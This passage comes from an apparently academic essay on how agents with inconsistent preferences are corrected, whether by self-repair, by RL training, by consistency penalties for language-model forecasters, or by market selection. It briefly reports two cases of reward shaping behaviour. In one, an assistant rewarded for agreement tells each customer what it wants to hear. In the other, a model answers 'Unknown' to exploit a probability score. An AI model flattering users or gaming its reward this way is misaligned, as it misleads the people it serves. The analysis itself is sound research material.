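Self-revision also requires a realistic risk of loss large enough for the agent to prioritize the problem. We can estimate this risk from how often the agent is exposed to losing trades and the margin it loses on each. The agent with three items and random offers lost a sixth of a cent per step. If working out better preferences cost $10 worth of time, the repair would pay for itself after 6,000 steps. With 100 items, only one offer in 9,900 moved the agent around its circle, so the same repair would take 9.9 million steps to pay for itself. In that case, an agent that expected to make only a million more choices would do better to keep its circular preferences.

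If an adversary appears and takes a cent from the agent at every step, the repair pays for itself after 1,000 steps. An agent could therefore ignore an inconsistency for years and then have a strong reason to fix it within a day. It would also need to notice the adversary, because an estimate of future losses based on past ones would be far too low.

Even then, reforming its preferences may not be the easiest response. Mr S. could refuse to trade with the head of department, or remember which posts he has given up. Either narrow rule would stop the loss, leaving him no reason to do anything more. His preferences would stay circular until someone found a way around the rule. An agent that makes the easiest fix after each loss could collect many such rules without becoming much more coherent.

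### Treating the loss as a reason to change

An agent might notice that its trades lose it money and still not blame its preferences, since it wanted every trade. Mr S., for example, has post A and three cents less after three swaps. He prefers A for free to A for three cents, so he seems to have made a mistake. But he also prefers A for three cents to B for two cents, B for two cents to C for one cent, and C for one cent to A for free. He could break this circle by giving up any one of the four preferences, including his preference for keeping the three cents, and the axioms don't determine which one he should give up.

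AI Impacts gives a partial answer. If money can buy everything in the circle, then losing money means losing some of those things for nothing. An agent that stopped caring about small sums would also have to stop caring about whatever they could buy. So Mr S. has a reason to change his preferences among the posts instead, as long as he has other uses for money.

Grace leaves open whether a truly incoherent agent should, by its own standards, want to reform. She guesses that in practice such agents often do want to, and people do try to resolve conflicts among their desires. But some people would agree with Isaac Levi that the loss is more like a tax. An agent that holds this view can meet every other condition and still keep taking the loss.

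### Being able to change

The last condition is that the agent can change its own preferences. A person may decide that her Allais answers are a mistake and still feel drawn to the certain million. A program may be able to read its table of comparisons but not edit it. Either could adopt a rule for overriding the preference, but this would be resolute choice, which leaves the preference itself unchanged.

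An outside party with power over the agent, such as its creators, may also be able to change its preferences, and AI Impacts allows that similar conditions could apply to them. But outsiders may have a different aim. Grace imagines an owner who refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and whose program then buys her one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The program's preferences are coherent, but together they have wasted money. The owner therefore has a reason to give the program preferences like her own, which will make it more coherent only if hers are more coherent than its current ones.

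### A repair can leave the cycle in place

An agent that meets all four conditions can still revise its preferences without making them coherent. Grace's agent with circular preferences among fruits already valued bananas and oranges equally. It decided to value oranges and pears equally too, but its preferences were still circular.

Suppose the agent accepts swaps between fruits it finds equally good and pays a cent to swap for any fruit it prefers. Before the repair, an exploiter could lead it from an apple to a pear, an orange, a banana and back to an apple, collecting three cents. After the repair, the swap from pear to orange is free, so the exploiter can still lead the agent around the same cycle but collects only two cents per round.

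If the agent also decides to value pears and apples equally, each round costs it one cent. If it then decides to value apples and bananas equally, the cycle disappears, along with all its preferences among the fruits. It could instead have removed the cycle in one step by reversing its preference for pears over apples, which would rank apples first, bananas and oranges equal second, and pears last.

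How often such failures happen depends on how the agent chooses what to change. Suppose someone fills in the shopping program's 4,950 comparisons by tossing a coin. Any three products then have a one in four chance of forming a cycle, so about 40,400 of the 161,700 triples are cyclic.

The program detects one cyclic triple and reverses one of its three comparisons. Each comparison belongs to 98 triples, so the reversal breaks that cycle and, on average, about 24 others, but it also creates about 24 new ones. The expected number of cyclic triples falls by only one, from about 40,400, and roughly two times in five the actual number rises.

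A program that is almost consistent can also become less consistent when it tries to fix a cycle. Suppose again that its only fault is preferring the worst product to the best, which produces 98 cyclic triples. It finds the one in which it prefers the best product to the 50th, the 50th to the worst, and the worst to the best. If it reverses its preference for the worst product over the best, all 98 cyclic triples disappear. If it instead reverses its preference for the best product over the 50th, the total rises to 145.

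The program can avoid such mistakes by checking the rest of its table. Suppose it reverses a comparison only when the losing product beats at least as many other products as the winning one does. Every such reversal reduces the number of cyclic triples, and one is always available while any cycle remains, so the procedure must end in a consistent ranking. An agent that reacts to each inconsistency separately has no such assurance of progress and may keep reversing comparisons for a long time.

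### The cost of a small repair

An agent that wants to become coherent would presumably like to keep as many of its existing preferences as it can. The program with random comparisons must reverse more than 400 of them to remove all of its roughly 40,400 cycles, because each reversal affects only 98 triples. It never needs to reverse more than 2,475, which is half the comparisons, because it can choose any order and, if more than half its comparisons disagree with that order, use the reverse order instead.

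Finding the exact minimum is much harder. Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem. They draw an arrow between each pair of options, pointing to the one the agent likes less, and look for the smallest set of arrows whose removal would break every cycle. In *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, the pseudonymous writer niplav proves that finding the closest consistent ranking is NP-hard. No known method for solving NP-hard problems stays fast in every case as the number of options grows, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Trying every order is impractical, since 100 products can be ordered in more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways.

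The problem is easier when preferences have a simple structure. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer studied the same problem in voting, where the aim is to find the ranking that disagrees with the fewest majority decisions. He showed how to divide it into smaller problems when some candidates are similar. For example, if all the teas compare in the same way with every other product, the shopping program can rank the teas among themselves and then treat them as a single item. When the comparisons divide like this at every level, the time needed grows only in proportion to the size of the problem.

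Approximate methods are fast even without such structure. Jiang, Lim and colleagues developed HodgeRank, which scores the options so that the differences between scores fit the agent's comparisons as closely as possible. This is ordinary least squares, the method statisticians use to fit a line to data. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of options, so 100 products take on the order of a million steps, a fraction of a second on a modern computer. If the agent has compared every pair, the result is the same as ranking products by how many others they beat.

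HodgeRank is fast, but it may overturn more preferences than necessary. When niplav compared it with the exact method on small sets of options, the exact method more often preserved the parts of the original preferences that were already consistent. Other approximate methods have done well in practice. In work that niplav cites, Sun and colleagues repaired inconsistent hierarchies of categories by combining several ranking techniques. Their combination discarded few comparisons, usually fewer than simple step-by-step approximations to the exact answer did. Separately, Kirchner trained a neural network that could recover an underlying order even when 10% of the comparisons were noise.

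If the agent only wants to be consistent and doesn't care how many of its old preferences it keeps, it can rebuild its ranking from scratch. It adds the products to a list one at a time, comparing each new product with the one in the middle, then with the middle of whichever half remains, and so on until it finds the right place. For 100 products this takes fewer than 600 comparisons, and it always produces a single ranking. So computation alone shouldn't slow down an agent with a few hundred options that it can compare quickly. Computation becomes a serious obstacle when the agent insists on the smallest possible change, or when there are billions of options.

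### Different repairs, different preferences

If the old preferences contained cycles, the quick method's new ranking depends on the order in which the agent took the products. But even the smallest possible repair can allow more than one ranking.

Mr S. can remove the cycle in his preferences by reversing any one of the three. If he reverses his preference for C over A, he will rank A, the full professorship, first. If he reverses A over B, he will rank B, the associate professorship, first, and if he reverses B over C, he will rank C, the assistant professorship, first. Each change keeps two of his three original preferences, so none is closer than the others to what he wanted before. Grace expects reformed agents to resemble their earlier selves, only with less conflict. All three changes fit that description, but each gives Mr S. a different first choice.

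He could also stop trying to rank the posts. HodgeRank would give all three the same score. Atkinson (2024) proposes a similar method for elections, treating cycles of votes as uninformative ties and ranking the candidates by whatever evidence remains. Mr S. would then be indifferent among the posts and wouldn't pay to swap them, but he would have lost every preference in the cycle.

The number of equally small repairs can grow very quickly with the number of options. In the extreme case of an agent with no preferences among five options, niplav shows that all 120 possible rankings are equally close to its starting point. Choosing the smallest repair would therefore not determine how an agent with many gaps in its preferences fills them.

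The smallest repair can also reverse a preference that the agent considers important. Suppose someone prefers tea to both coffee and cocoa, and prefers both coffee and cocoa to water, but prefers water to tea. Her preference for water over tea is part of two cycles. Reversing it removes both, so this is the smallest repair, even if she feels most strongly about that preference, because the size of a repair depends only on the number of reversals. However, if an agent strictly prefers every option in one group to every option in another, niplav proves that the smallest repair will preserve those preferences, however inconsistent the agent's preferences are within each group.

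These methods apply to outcomes that are certain, and repairing preferences over lotteries is less well understood. Even a few outcomes can form infinitely many lotteries, so an agent can't list all its comparisons. niplav tried two ways of representing inconsistent preferences over lotteries and found neither satisfactory. Someone who gives the usual Allais answers can remove the conflict by changing either one. If she changes the first, she gives up a certain $1 million for a lottery with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. If she changes the second, she prefers an 11% chance of $1 million to a 10% chance of $5 million. The independence axiom permits either change, so it doesn't determine whether she becomes bolder or more cautious.

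## When training does the correcting

An agent doesn't have to notice or repair its own inconsistencies if something else is changing it. Most current AI systems get their habits from training, in which a program called an optimizer repeatedly adjusts the system's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the trainer gives what the system does a score, called reward, and the optimizer makes whatever earned more reward more likely. Of the four conditions for self-revision, only the one about loss still applies, and it now requires the inconsistency to lower the reward in situations that come up during training.

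### What training corrects

Reward is already a single number, and training raises its average. An agent that earned the highest possible average reward would therefore maximize expected utility, with reward as the utility. The trainer supplies the utility function, and training moves behaviour toward maximizing it wherever one choice earns more reward than another.

Suppose, for example, that a trainer uses Allais's lotteries and gives one point for every million dollars won. L2 then earns 1.39 points on average and L1 earns 1, while L4 earns 0.5 and L3 earns 0.11, so training on both choices pushes the agent toward L2 and L4. If the trainer instead gives one point for a prize of any size, L1 averages 1 point and L2 averages 0.99, while L3 averages 0.11 and L4 averages 0.10, so training pushes the agent toward L1 and L3. Both pairs of choices satisfy the independence axiom.

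But an agent that starts with the usual answers, L1 and L4, might face only the second choice in training. With one point per million, L4 is already the better answer there, so the agent has no reason to change, even though its two answers contradict each other.

Reward can favour inconsistency. A sales assistant rewarded for agreeing with each customer learns to tell one that tea is better than coffee and another the opposite. Its stated preferences about drinks become less coherent as it becomes more coherent about pleasing customers.

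### How long a losing trade can survive

An invented example gives a sense of the speed. An agent sometimes gets an offer to swap an item for an identical one at a cost of e. It accepts with probability p, which depends on one parameter θ:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)).

The offer costs the agent e × p on average. The optimizer changes θ in proportion to the slope of the average reward, a method called gradient ascent. If h is the learning rate, which sets the size of the changes, and f is the share of updates on which the offer appears, then on average

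change in θ per update = −h × e × f × p(1 − p).

To find how many updates the agent needs to go from accepting 99% of the time to accepting 1% of the time, we add up 1/(p(1 − p)), which equals 2 + exp(θ) + exp(−θ), over the range of θ from ln 99 to −ln 99. The total is 4 ln 99 + 2(99 − 1/99), or about 216, so

number of updates ≈ 216/(h × e × f).

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a cost of one cent (e = 0.01), the agent needs about 216,000 updates if the offer appears every time, and about 216 million if it appears once in a thousand updates. Exposure and margin together set both the loss per step and the speed of learning here, and halving either one doubles the time.

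The agent spends most of that time above 90% or below 10%. When the offer appears every time, the agent takes about 95,000 updates to go from 99% to 90%, only 27,000 to go from 90% to 10%, and another 95,000 to reach 1%. The factor p(1 − p) is 25 times smaller at 99% than at 50%, so a firm habit changes slowly even though the agent loses the most from it. An agent that started at 99.9% would need about two million updates to reach 0.1%.

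The agent's total loss during training doesn't depend on how much each offer costs or how often it comes, because a smaller or rarer loss lasts longer. The agent accepts half the offers on average over the whole period, so it loses about $1,080 regardless.

These figures depend on the learning rule. One popular method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has a language model answer the same prompt several times and compares the rewards. It usually then divides each difference by the spread of rewards in the group. If the groups are large and nothing else affects the reward, the cost e cancels out, so a one-cent mistake gets the same correction as a one-dollar mistake. The agent in the example then needs only about 39/(h × f) updates, or 390 when the offer always appears. In practice, other things usually affect the reward too. If they change it by dollars, one cent is again small relative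 to the spread, and the mistake gets only a small correction.

Even after all those updates, the agent has only learned to refuse one trade and hasn't acquired a consistent ranking of anything. If the shopping program with 4,950 random comparisons learned to refuse one swap, it would still have about 40,000 cycles. If each comparison had its own parameter and the offers came up equally often, the program would need more than a billion updates to learn to refuse every losing swap. A neural network uses the same parameters for many different choices, so what it learns about one trade may carry over to others, but how far is an empirical question.

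### Learners with a guarantee

For some learning rules, mathematicians have proved a limit on regret, which is how much less a learner has earned in total than the best fixed rule would have earned on the same sequence.

Suppose a learner chooses among three goods without knowing which of the six possible rankings will give the highest payoff. It starts by giving every ranking equal weight. In each round it picks a ranking at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and follows it. It then sees the payoff every ranking would have given, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies each ranking's weight by exp(h × payoff). Rankings with consistently higher payoffs soon hold most of the weight.

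With N rankings and T rounds, the learner's expected regret is at most

ln N/h + hT/8.

The first term is the cost of finding the best ranking, which falls if the learner reacts more strongly. The second is the cost of reacting to chance results, which rises. With the best choice of h, the average regret per round is at most √(ln N/(2T)), so it falls below e after about

ln N/(2e²)

rounds. For six rankings and a regret of 0.01, that is about 9,000 rounds. The result holds for any sequence of payoffs, including one that an adversary has chosen to make learning hard.

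The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of rankings. A hundred products have about 10¹⁵⁸ rankings, but the formula gives only 1.8 million rounds. The obstacle is computation, because the learner would have to keep a weight for every ranking.

This rule would also correct the agent with the worthless swap faster. Each update changes the odds of accepting by the same factor, however firm the habit is. At the same learning rate of 0.1, the agent's probability of accepting would fall from 99% to 1% in about 9,200 updates instead of 216,000.

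The guarantee is weaker for most agents in training, because they see only the payoff from the option they chose. The number of rounds they need grows roughly in proportion to the number of options, and cutting the regret to a tenth takes a hundred times as many rounds. If the relevant offers come up once in a thousand rounds, an agent needs nine million rounds to get 9,000 useful ones.

A learner can also have low regret without having coherent preferences. When two rankings earn almost the same reward, it may follow one in this round and the other in the next. Its choices can form a cycle for as long as the cycle reduces its reward very little.

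### A guarantee without a deadline

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proves a related result about beliefs. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each probability is the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. Traders, which are programs with limited running time, buy and sell at these prices. The algorithm guarantees that no trader can exploit the market, meaning that no trader's possible winnings can grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded.

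At most one of the statements "this program will output 0" and "this program will output 1" can be true. If the algorithm prices both at 60 cents, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of $1.20 and will owe at most $1. The guarantee allows a single sure profit like this. But if the algorithm made the same mistake on an endless series of such pairs, a trader that could recognize them would make unlimited profits, which the guarantee rules out. So the algorithm must eventually price such pairs consistently, even when it can't yet work out what any of the programs will do.

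The algorithm does this by combining the traders into one fund and then finding prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing. To keep the fund's risk finite, it gives each trader on its list at most half the weight of the one before, so traders far down the list have little influence. The proof sets an upper limit on each trader's winnings, but the limit for the fiftieth trader is more than a quadrillion dollars.

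Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence bounds are poor, and they prove that even for a better algorithm of this kind, no computable formula could bound how long convergence takes. Such a formula would give, for every provable statement, a day after which its probability stays above any chosen level short of 100%. We could then test whether a statement is provable by searching at the same time for a proof and for a day on which its probability was below the formula's bound. One of the two searches would always succeed. But no program can decide provability for every statement in a theory this rich, so the formula can't exist.

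The pressure on such a reasoner is therefore certain to work eventually, but nobody can calculate in general how long it will take. It also affects only beliefs, because the algorithm makes no decisions.

### Consistent estimates of value

Many reinforcement learners store an estimate of how good each situation is, called its value, and these estimates can contradict one another. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, which Wentworth published in 2024, explains this with a game. A player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it, and only the final number scores. The value of a number at a given turn is the best final score the player can still reach from it. From 23, the player can stay or move to 22, 25 or 70, so

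V(23, turn 5) = the largest of V(22, turn 6), V(23, turn 6), V(25, turn 6) and V(70, turn 6).

This is a Bellman equation. If a table of values gives 23 a value of 80 at turn 5 but gives none of the four possible next numbers a value above 60, at least one of these five entries is wrong. We can tell this without knowing how the game scores the final number. If every such equation holds and the entries for the final numbers match their scores, a player who always moves to the next number with the highest value will play perfectly.

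A system whose values break these equations isn't maximizing any utility function over final outcomes. Wentworth applies the same test to choices. An agent with circular choices among pizza, carrots and cookies fails it, unless it values all three equally.

The test applies only to goals about final outcomes. If the player could also score points along the way, an observer could choose those points to make any table fit, as in Shah's construction. Training prevents this because the trainer has already fixed the rewards. The test also requires more than one route to the same outcome. If the player could reach each position in only one way, an observer could find final scores that fit any set of choices.

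Some training methods correct violations of the Bellman equation directly. In Q-learning, the learner moves a stored value part of the way toward the value the equation requires. If it closes a tenth of the gap on each visit and the later values are right, an error of five points falls below 0.05 after 44 visits. That is much faster than the correction of the worthless swap, but a correction to the last turn's values may take ten rounds of updates to reach the first turn.

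The learner also has to visit a situation before it can correct its estimate. It tends to choose a position it overrates, get disappointing results, and lower the estimate. But it tends to avoid a position it underrates, so that mistake can last indefinitely. This is why trainers often make learners try some random moves.

Wentworth's argument leaves out chance, so it bears more on circular preferences than on the independence axiom. It also doesn't cover approximate coherence, and so doesn't establish how much performance an agent loses when its values are only slightly inconsistent.

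### Coherence as a by-product

Training a language model for another task can make it more coherent, at least about probabilities. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, to forecast events. They used other language models to turn news articles into about 52,000 questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine, and added 2,000 yes-or-no questions from a forecasting site. The model gave an answer and a probability q that the answer was right. Training took about 1,300 updates with a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the spread of rewards.

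For the news questions, the model received one point for a correct answer, plus a score based on q, the probability it gave that its answer was right. This score was 2q − q² if the answer was right and −q² if it was wrong. If the true chance of being right is c, the score averages 2cq − q², which is highest when q equals c. Missing c by an amount d lowers the average by d². The reward therefore encourages accurate probabilities, which are coherent.

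However, the reward evaluates each answer separately and doesn't distinguish incoherence from other errors. Suppose a yes-or-no event has an even chance. A forecaster that gives 60% to the event and 60% to its opposite loses 0.01 on each question. A forecaster that gives 60% and 40% is coherent but loses the same amount. A forecaster that moves from 90% and 10% to 60% and 60% becomes incoherent but earns a higher reward.

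Chandak and colleagues then tested the model on related questions about events up to 2028. The questions came from Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, who also devised ten checks and a measure of how far someone could exploit each violation. Some of the results were:

| Check | Violation before training | Violation after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
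| "A and B" fits the separate probabilities of A and B | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| If A implies B, B is at least as likely as A | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Rewording a question doesn't change the answer | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten checks together | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

On a second, statistical measure, the overall violation fell by only 4%. The improvements of 44% and 19% claimed in the paper's main text don't match these detailed results.

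Nobody had trained the model on these checks, so some coherence carried over to untrained cases. But the average gain was small, the paper gives no margin of error for it, and the simplest check got worse. Chandak and colleagues don't explain why. The reason may be that most of the training questions had a name or a place as the answer, so the model rarely had to judge whether something would happen. In a separate comparison, training only on such open questions didn't improve its yes-or-no forecasts.

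Tests with other rewards show how closely a model's behavior follows its reward. When the model was rewarded only for correct answers, its probability scores fell below zero, which is worse than always claiming no confidence. When it was rewarded only for the probability score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, a safe answer because it scores about zero. With both rewards combined, it gave that answer about 4% of the time.

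An example from the training run gives an idea of the speed. The question was which country would face a new 25% American tariff by the end of July 2025, and the correct answer was India. The untrained model's answer was South Korea, with 85% confidence. Its confidence in that answer was down to 60% at checkpoint 400, and at checkpoint 800 it was still wrong but only 30% confident. The model initially lost 0.72 points on this question, so the pressure was much stronger than a one-cent loss would exert.

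### Training for consistency itself

A trainer can also penalize inconsistency directly. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, did this for a form of incoherence that appears when a model answers the same question repeatedly. A forecaster that expects to be 70% confident in an answer after a few more repetitions, and will learn nothing new in between, should be 70% confident now. The researchers asked two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to produce long lists of answers to multiple-choice questions. In an example with Llama, the probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

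Kim and colleagues trained the models to skip this early drift. They estimated the model's average prediction at two points, up to six answers ahead, and penalized the difference between them. They used the later prediction as the fixed target, so they didn't need the correct answers. They also proved that if this difference, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most ε, the expected drift in any quantity between −1 and 1 is at most √(2ε). For example, a difference of 0.005 limits the expected drift to 0.1.

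The training questions all came from a test of common sense. Llama trained on only 20 groups of answer sequences and OLMo on 12, with each group built around a single question. Drift still fell substantially in both models, on the common-sense test and on two tests they hadn't trained on, one of science and one of general knowledge.

The training didn't reliably make the probabilities more accurate. With five of Llama's own earlier answers in the prompt, the average gap between its confidence and its actual success rate fell from 0.197 to 0.067 on common sense and from 0.126 to 0.085 on science, but rose from 0.128 to 0.157 on general knowledge. The number of correct answers hardly changed. Since the target is the model's own later opinion, training can make a false belief more stable.

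Gains in consistency also carry over more easily to new questions than to new kinds of consistency. Paleka and colleagues tried correcting a forecaster's answers without retraining it. Their program asks the forecaster several related questions, works out how a trader could exploit inconsistencies between the answers, and adjusts them accordingly. Correcting for one consistency check made the forecaster more consistent on that check, especially when the check compared an event with its opposite. But it didn't reliably improve consistency on other checks or the accuracy of the forecasts.

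### Penalties taken from the theorems

To avoid choosing checks one by one, the economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) proposes three penalties in *Revealed Rationality*. They are based on theorems that state exactly when a set of answers fits some probabilities, some utility function, or both. When such a penalty is zero, no other test of the same answers could show that they break the standard in question.

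The penalty for incoherent beliefs is the largest profit a bettor could guarantee with bets totaling at most $1. To the person who gives heads 60% and tails 70%, the bettor sells one bet on each outcome, each paying 50 cents if it wins. He collects 30 + 35 = 65 cents and pays out 50 cents whichever way the coin lands, so the penalty is 0.15. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) shows that this number is also the distance to the nearest coherent answers, measured by the largest change to any one probability. In this example, those answers are 45% and 55%. An optimizer can therefore use the penalty to determine which way to move the probabilities as well as how far.

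The second penalty applies to choices from a budget. The shopper twice spent $5 when the basket she bought in the other month would have cost $4. We can remove the contradiction by ignoring any alternative that would have saved her less than a fifth of her budget, so the penalty is 0.2. As an alternative penalty, Andrews considers the money pump index of Echenique and colleagues, which is also 20% here. That index can jump when a choice changes slightly, which makes it awkward for training.

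The third penalty tests beliefs and preferences together. Suppose an agent buys tickets that pay $1 if it rains and tickets that pay $1 if it stays dry. With $5.30 to spend, it buys six rain tickets at 55 cents and four dry tickets at 50 cents. With $10.60, it buys eight rain tickets at 50 cents and twelve dry tickets at 55 cents. These purchases pass the second test, because the agent couldn't have afforded the second set of tickets the first time. But it first pays extra to bet more on rain, as if rain were more likely, and then pays extra to bet more on dry weather. No single probability of rain fits both choices if each extra dollar is worth no more to the agent than the one before. The penalty is one third, because the contradiction disappears only if we ignore differences in payout of up to a third.

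Andrews reports no experiment with these penalties, but if they work, the speed of correction would depend on the trainer, who writes the test problems and can choose how often to present them and how heavily to penalize each violation. In the example of the worthless swap, offering the swap at every update instead of once in a thousand cuts the time from 216 million updates to 216,000. Making the penalty a hundred times the original loss cuts it further, to about 2,160, if the learning rule stays stable with such large penalties. Inconsistencies that would almost never lead to a loss in ordinary life could then disappear early in training.

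The penalties leave two of the VNM axioms, continuity and completeness, largely untested. Andrews notes that continuity has no consequences for a finite set of choices. An agent that has to divide a budget must choose something even if it hasn't ranked all the options, so its answers can't show whether its preferences are complete.

An agent can also avoid the penalties in useless ways. A model that is always certain of the same outcome has coherent beliefs even if they are wrong, so Andrews wants trainers to combine his penalties with other rewards. He also recommends describing the same problem in several ways, so that a model has to be consistent across wordings, and keeping the model in one role, such as a weather forecaster, during each test. A model could pass such tests in every role and still contradict itself from one role to another.

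There is some evidence that training of this kind can generalize. Andrews cites Qiu and colleagues, who trained language models on the predictions of a program that applies Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The models got better at revising their own probabilities, including on new tasks. He also cites Betz and Richardson, who took models trained on artificial data and made their beliefs more coherent by training the models further on their own output.

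Andrews and Sarkar suggest using the betting penalty as a reward for a whole set of answers. They found that GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave almost perfectly coherent probabilities when they asked about 14 related events in one prompt, but not when they asked about each event separately. Training that scores each answer alone does little to reward a model for working out the related probabilities before it replies. Scoring the whole set would reward this, even when the questions are asked in separate conversations.

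## When coherent agents compete with incoherent ones

A population can become more coherent even if none of its members changes. If incoherent agents keep losing money to coherent ones, the coherent agents will own a growing share of the wealth. If incoherent agents leave fewer offspring, they will become rarer. Neither process requires anyone to notice a mistake or a trainer to choose a reward.

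Economists have relied on this idea since the 1950s. Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists may assume businesses maximize profit, because businesses that act like profit maximizers prosper, whatever their reasons, and those that don't lose resources. Tjalling Koopmans objected that if selection is the reason for the assumption, economists should model the selection itself. Blume and Easley survey attempts to do so in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (2008). They call the claim that markets move wealth toward rational decision-makers the market selection hypothesis.

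### Two bettors and a coin

The simplest example in the survey has traders bet repeatedly on the same kind of event, splitting their money in proportion to their beliefs. Suppose two bettors with $100 each bet on tosses of a fair coin. The accurate bettor thinks heads has a 50% chance, so she puts $50 on each side. The mistaken bettor thinks heads has a 60% chance, so he puts $60 on heads and $40 on tails. After the toss, they split the $200 in proportion to what each bet on the winning side.

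If the coin lands heads, she gets $90.91 and he gets $109.09. If it lands tails, she gets $111.11 and he gets $88.89. So heads multiplies his wealth relative to hers by 1.2, and tails multiplies it by 0.8. After one heads and one tails, he has 96 cents for every dollar she has. Over a long series, heads and tails come up about equally often, so his relative wealth typically halves every 34 bets.

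If he believes that heads has a chance of q, the logarithm of his relative wealth falls on average by

D = ½ ln(0.5/q) + ½ ln(0.5/(1 − q))

per bet. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true chances and his beliefs. When his error d is small, D is close to 2d², so

bets needed to halve his relative wealth ≈ ln 2/(2d²) ≈ 0.35/d².

| His belief in heads | Bets needed to halve his relative wealth |
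|---|---|
| 60% | 34 |
| 55% | 138 |
| 51% | 3,500 |
| 50.1% | 347,000 |

An error a tenth as large therefore lasts a hundred times as long. He can also be ahead for a while by luck. With a belief of 60%, he has about a 30% chance of being ahead after 34 bets and about a 3% chance after 340.

The share of the money staked on heads also implies a probability for heads. At the start, it's $110 of the $200, or 55%. As the accurate bettor wins most of the money, the implied probability approaches 50%, although neither bettor has learned anything. But the pool can't become more accurate than its best-informed member. If the two bettors believed 45% and 60%, the one who believed 45% would end up with nearly all the money, and the implied probability would settle at 45%.

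### What decides who survives

In 2000 the economist Alvaro Sandroni proved a general version of this result. If traders are equally patient and some have correct beliefs, only those with correct beliefs survive in the long run. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, showed that the result holds whenever the market is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Complete markets, where traders can bet on every possible event, are efficient in this sense. The proof also assumes that the economy's total wealth stays within fixed limits.

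Under these conditions, attitudes to risk make no difference to who survives. When the true chances and the traders' beliefs stay the same from one period to the next, as in the coin example, each trader has a survival index,

ln β − D,

where β measures patience, and any trader whose index is below the highest one eventually loses everything. For the two bettors, β is the share of their wealth that they put back into the pool after each toss, and they spend the rest. Suppose the accurate bettor puts back 95% and the mistaken one 98%. His index is now higher than hers, and his relative wealth doubles about every 65 bets even though he is still wrong about the coin.

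Traders can also lose by learning too slowly. Suppose two traders revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule and both will eventually learn the truth, but one has to estimate an extra quantity. Her wealth relative to the other trader's shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of periods. It goes to zero, but the number of periods has to grow a hundredfold for it to fall to a tenth of its value.

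The result can fail when markets are incomplete. In an example from the survey, an informed trader and an optimist can save only by buying the same asset, which doubles their money each period. The optimist always expects it to triple his money, so he saves more. The informed trader's share of their combined wealth falls from 50% to 2.5% in nine periods. She knows that he is wrong, but no available asset lets her bet against him. Blume and Easley explain that in a similar but more complicated example, adding the missing bets would drive out the optimist instead.

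The result can also fail if total wealth grows without limit, because the shape of a trader's utility function then affects the survival index. Kogan, Ross and colleagues later found that survival in such economies depends on how traders' forecast errors compare with their attitudes to risk.

### How slowly wealth moves

An investor who is certain to lose everything eventually may still be rich for a long time. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (Yan, 2008) models investors who disagree about the economy's average growth rate. If they all have the same preferences, those with incorrect beliefs can't survive in the limit, but when Yan calibrated the model, this selection was "excessively slow".

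The formula for the two bettors helps explain why. Suppose the economy's growth has a yearly standard deviation of three percentage points, and an investor's estimate of average growth is wrong by half a point. If investors have logarithmic utility and stake their wealth in proportion to their beliefs, D is the square of the error divided by twice the variance, or about 0.014 a year. The investor's relative wealth then takes about 50 years to halve. If the estimate is wrong by a tenth of a point, it takes about 1,250 years.

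Over such long periods, even slight differences in investors' preferences can matter more than the accuracy of their beliefs. Yan found that an irrational investor can come to dominate the market this way while his beliefs remain far from the truth.

Easley and Yang, in *Loss Aversion, Survival and Asset Prices*, studied selection among preferences instead of beliefs. Their two investors both have correct beliefs and can buy a bond or a stock. One is loss-averse. He cares about gains and losses on the stock beyond their effect on his spending, and he minds losses more than he enjoys gains. This makes him hold too little stock to keep up with the other investor. If the two are otherwise alike, he eventually loses everything, but in the calibrated model he still has, on average, more than half his initial share of the wealth after 100 years. A 2% advantage in patience is enough to reverse the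 result and let him dominate the market.

He loses his influence on prices much sooner, because he stops buying the stock and the other investor then sets its price. But Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2006) showed in *The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* that irrational traders can significantly affect prices even after their wealth has become negligible.

Incoherent agents' share of wealth may underestimate their effect on everyone else. Suppose traders with 99% of the money in a betting pool think a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening, and a trader with the other 1% thinks it has a 50% chance. If they all bet in proportion to their beliefs, a ticket that pays $1 after a disaster costs about 0.6 cents. Without the trader who holds 1% of the money, it would cost 0.1 cents.

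### From mistaken beliefs to inconsistent preferences

Most of these models are about agents whose beliefs are mistaken but coherent. The bettor who gives heads a 60% chance gives tails 40%, and he maximizes expected utility. All the traders in Sandroni's and Blume and Easley's theorems, including those who lose, also have coherent beliefs and maximize expected utility.

The arithmetic of relative wealth also applies to inconsistent preferences. If an inconsistency costs an agent a fraction m of its wealth every period, its wealth relative to a coherent rival's halves in about 0.69/m periods. With a loss of 1% per period, halving takes about 69 periods, and with a loss of 0.1% it takes about 690, ten times as long. For a belief error, a tenfold reduction in size makes halving take a hundred times as long.

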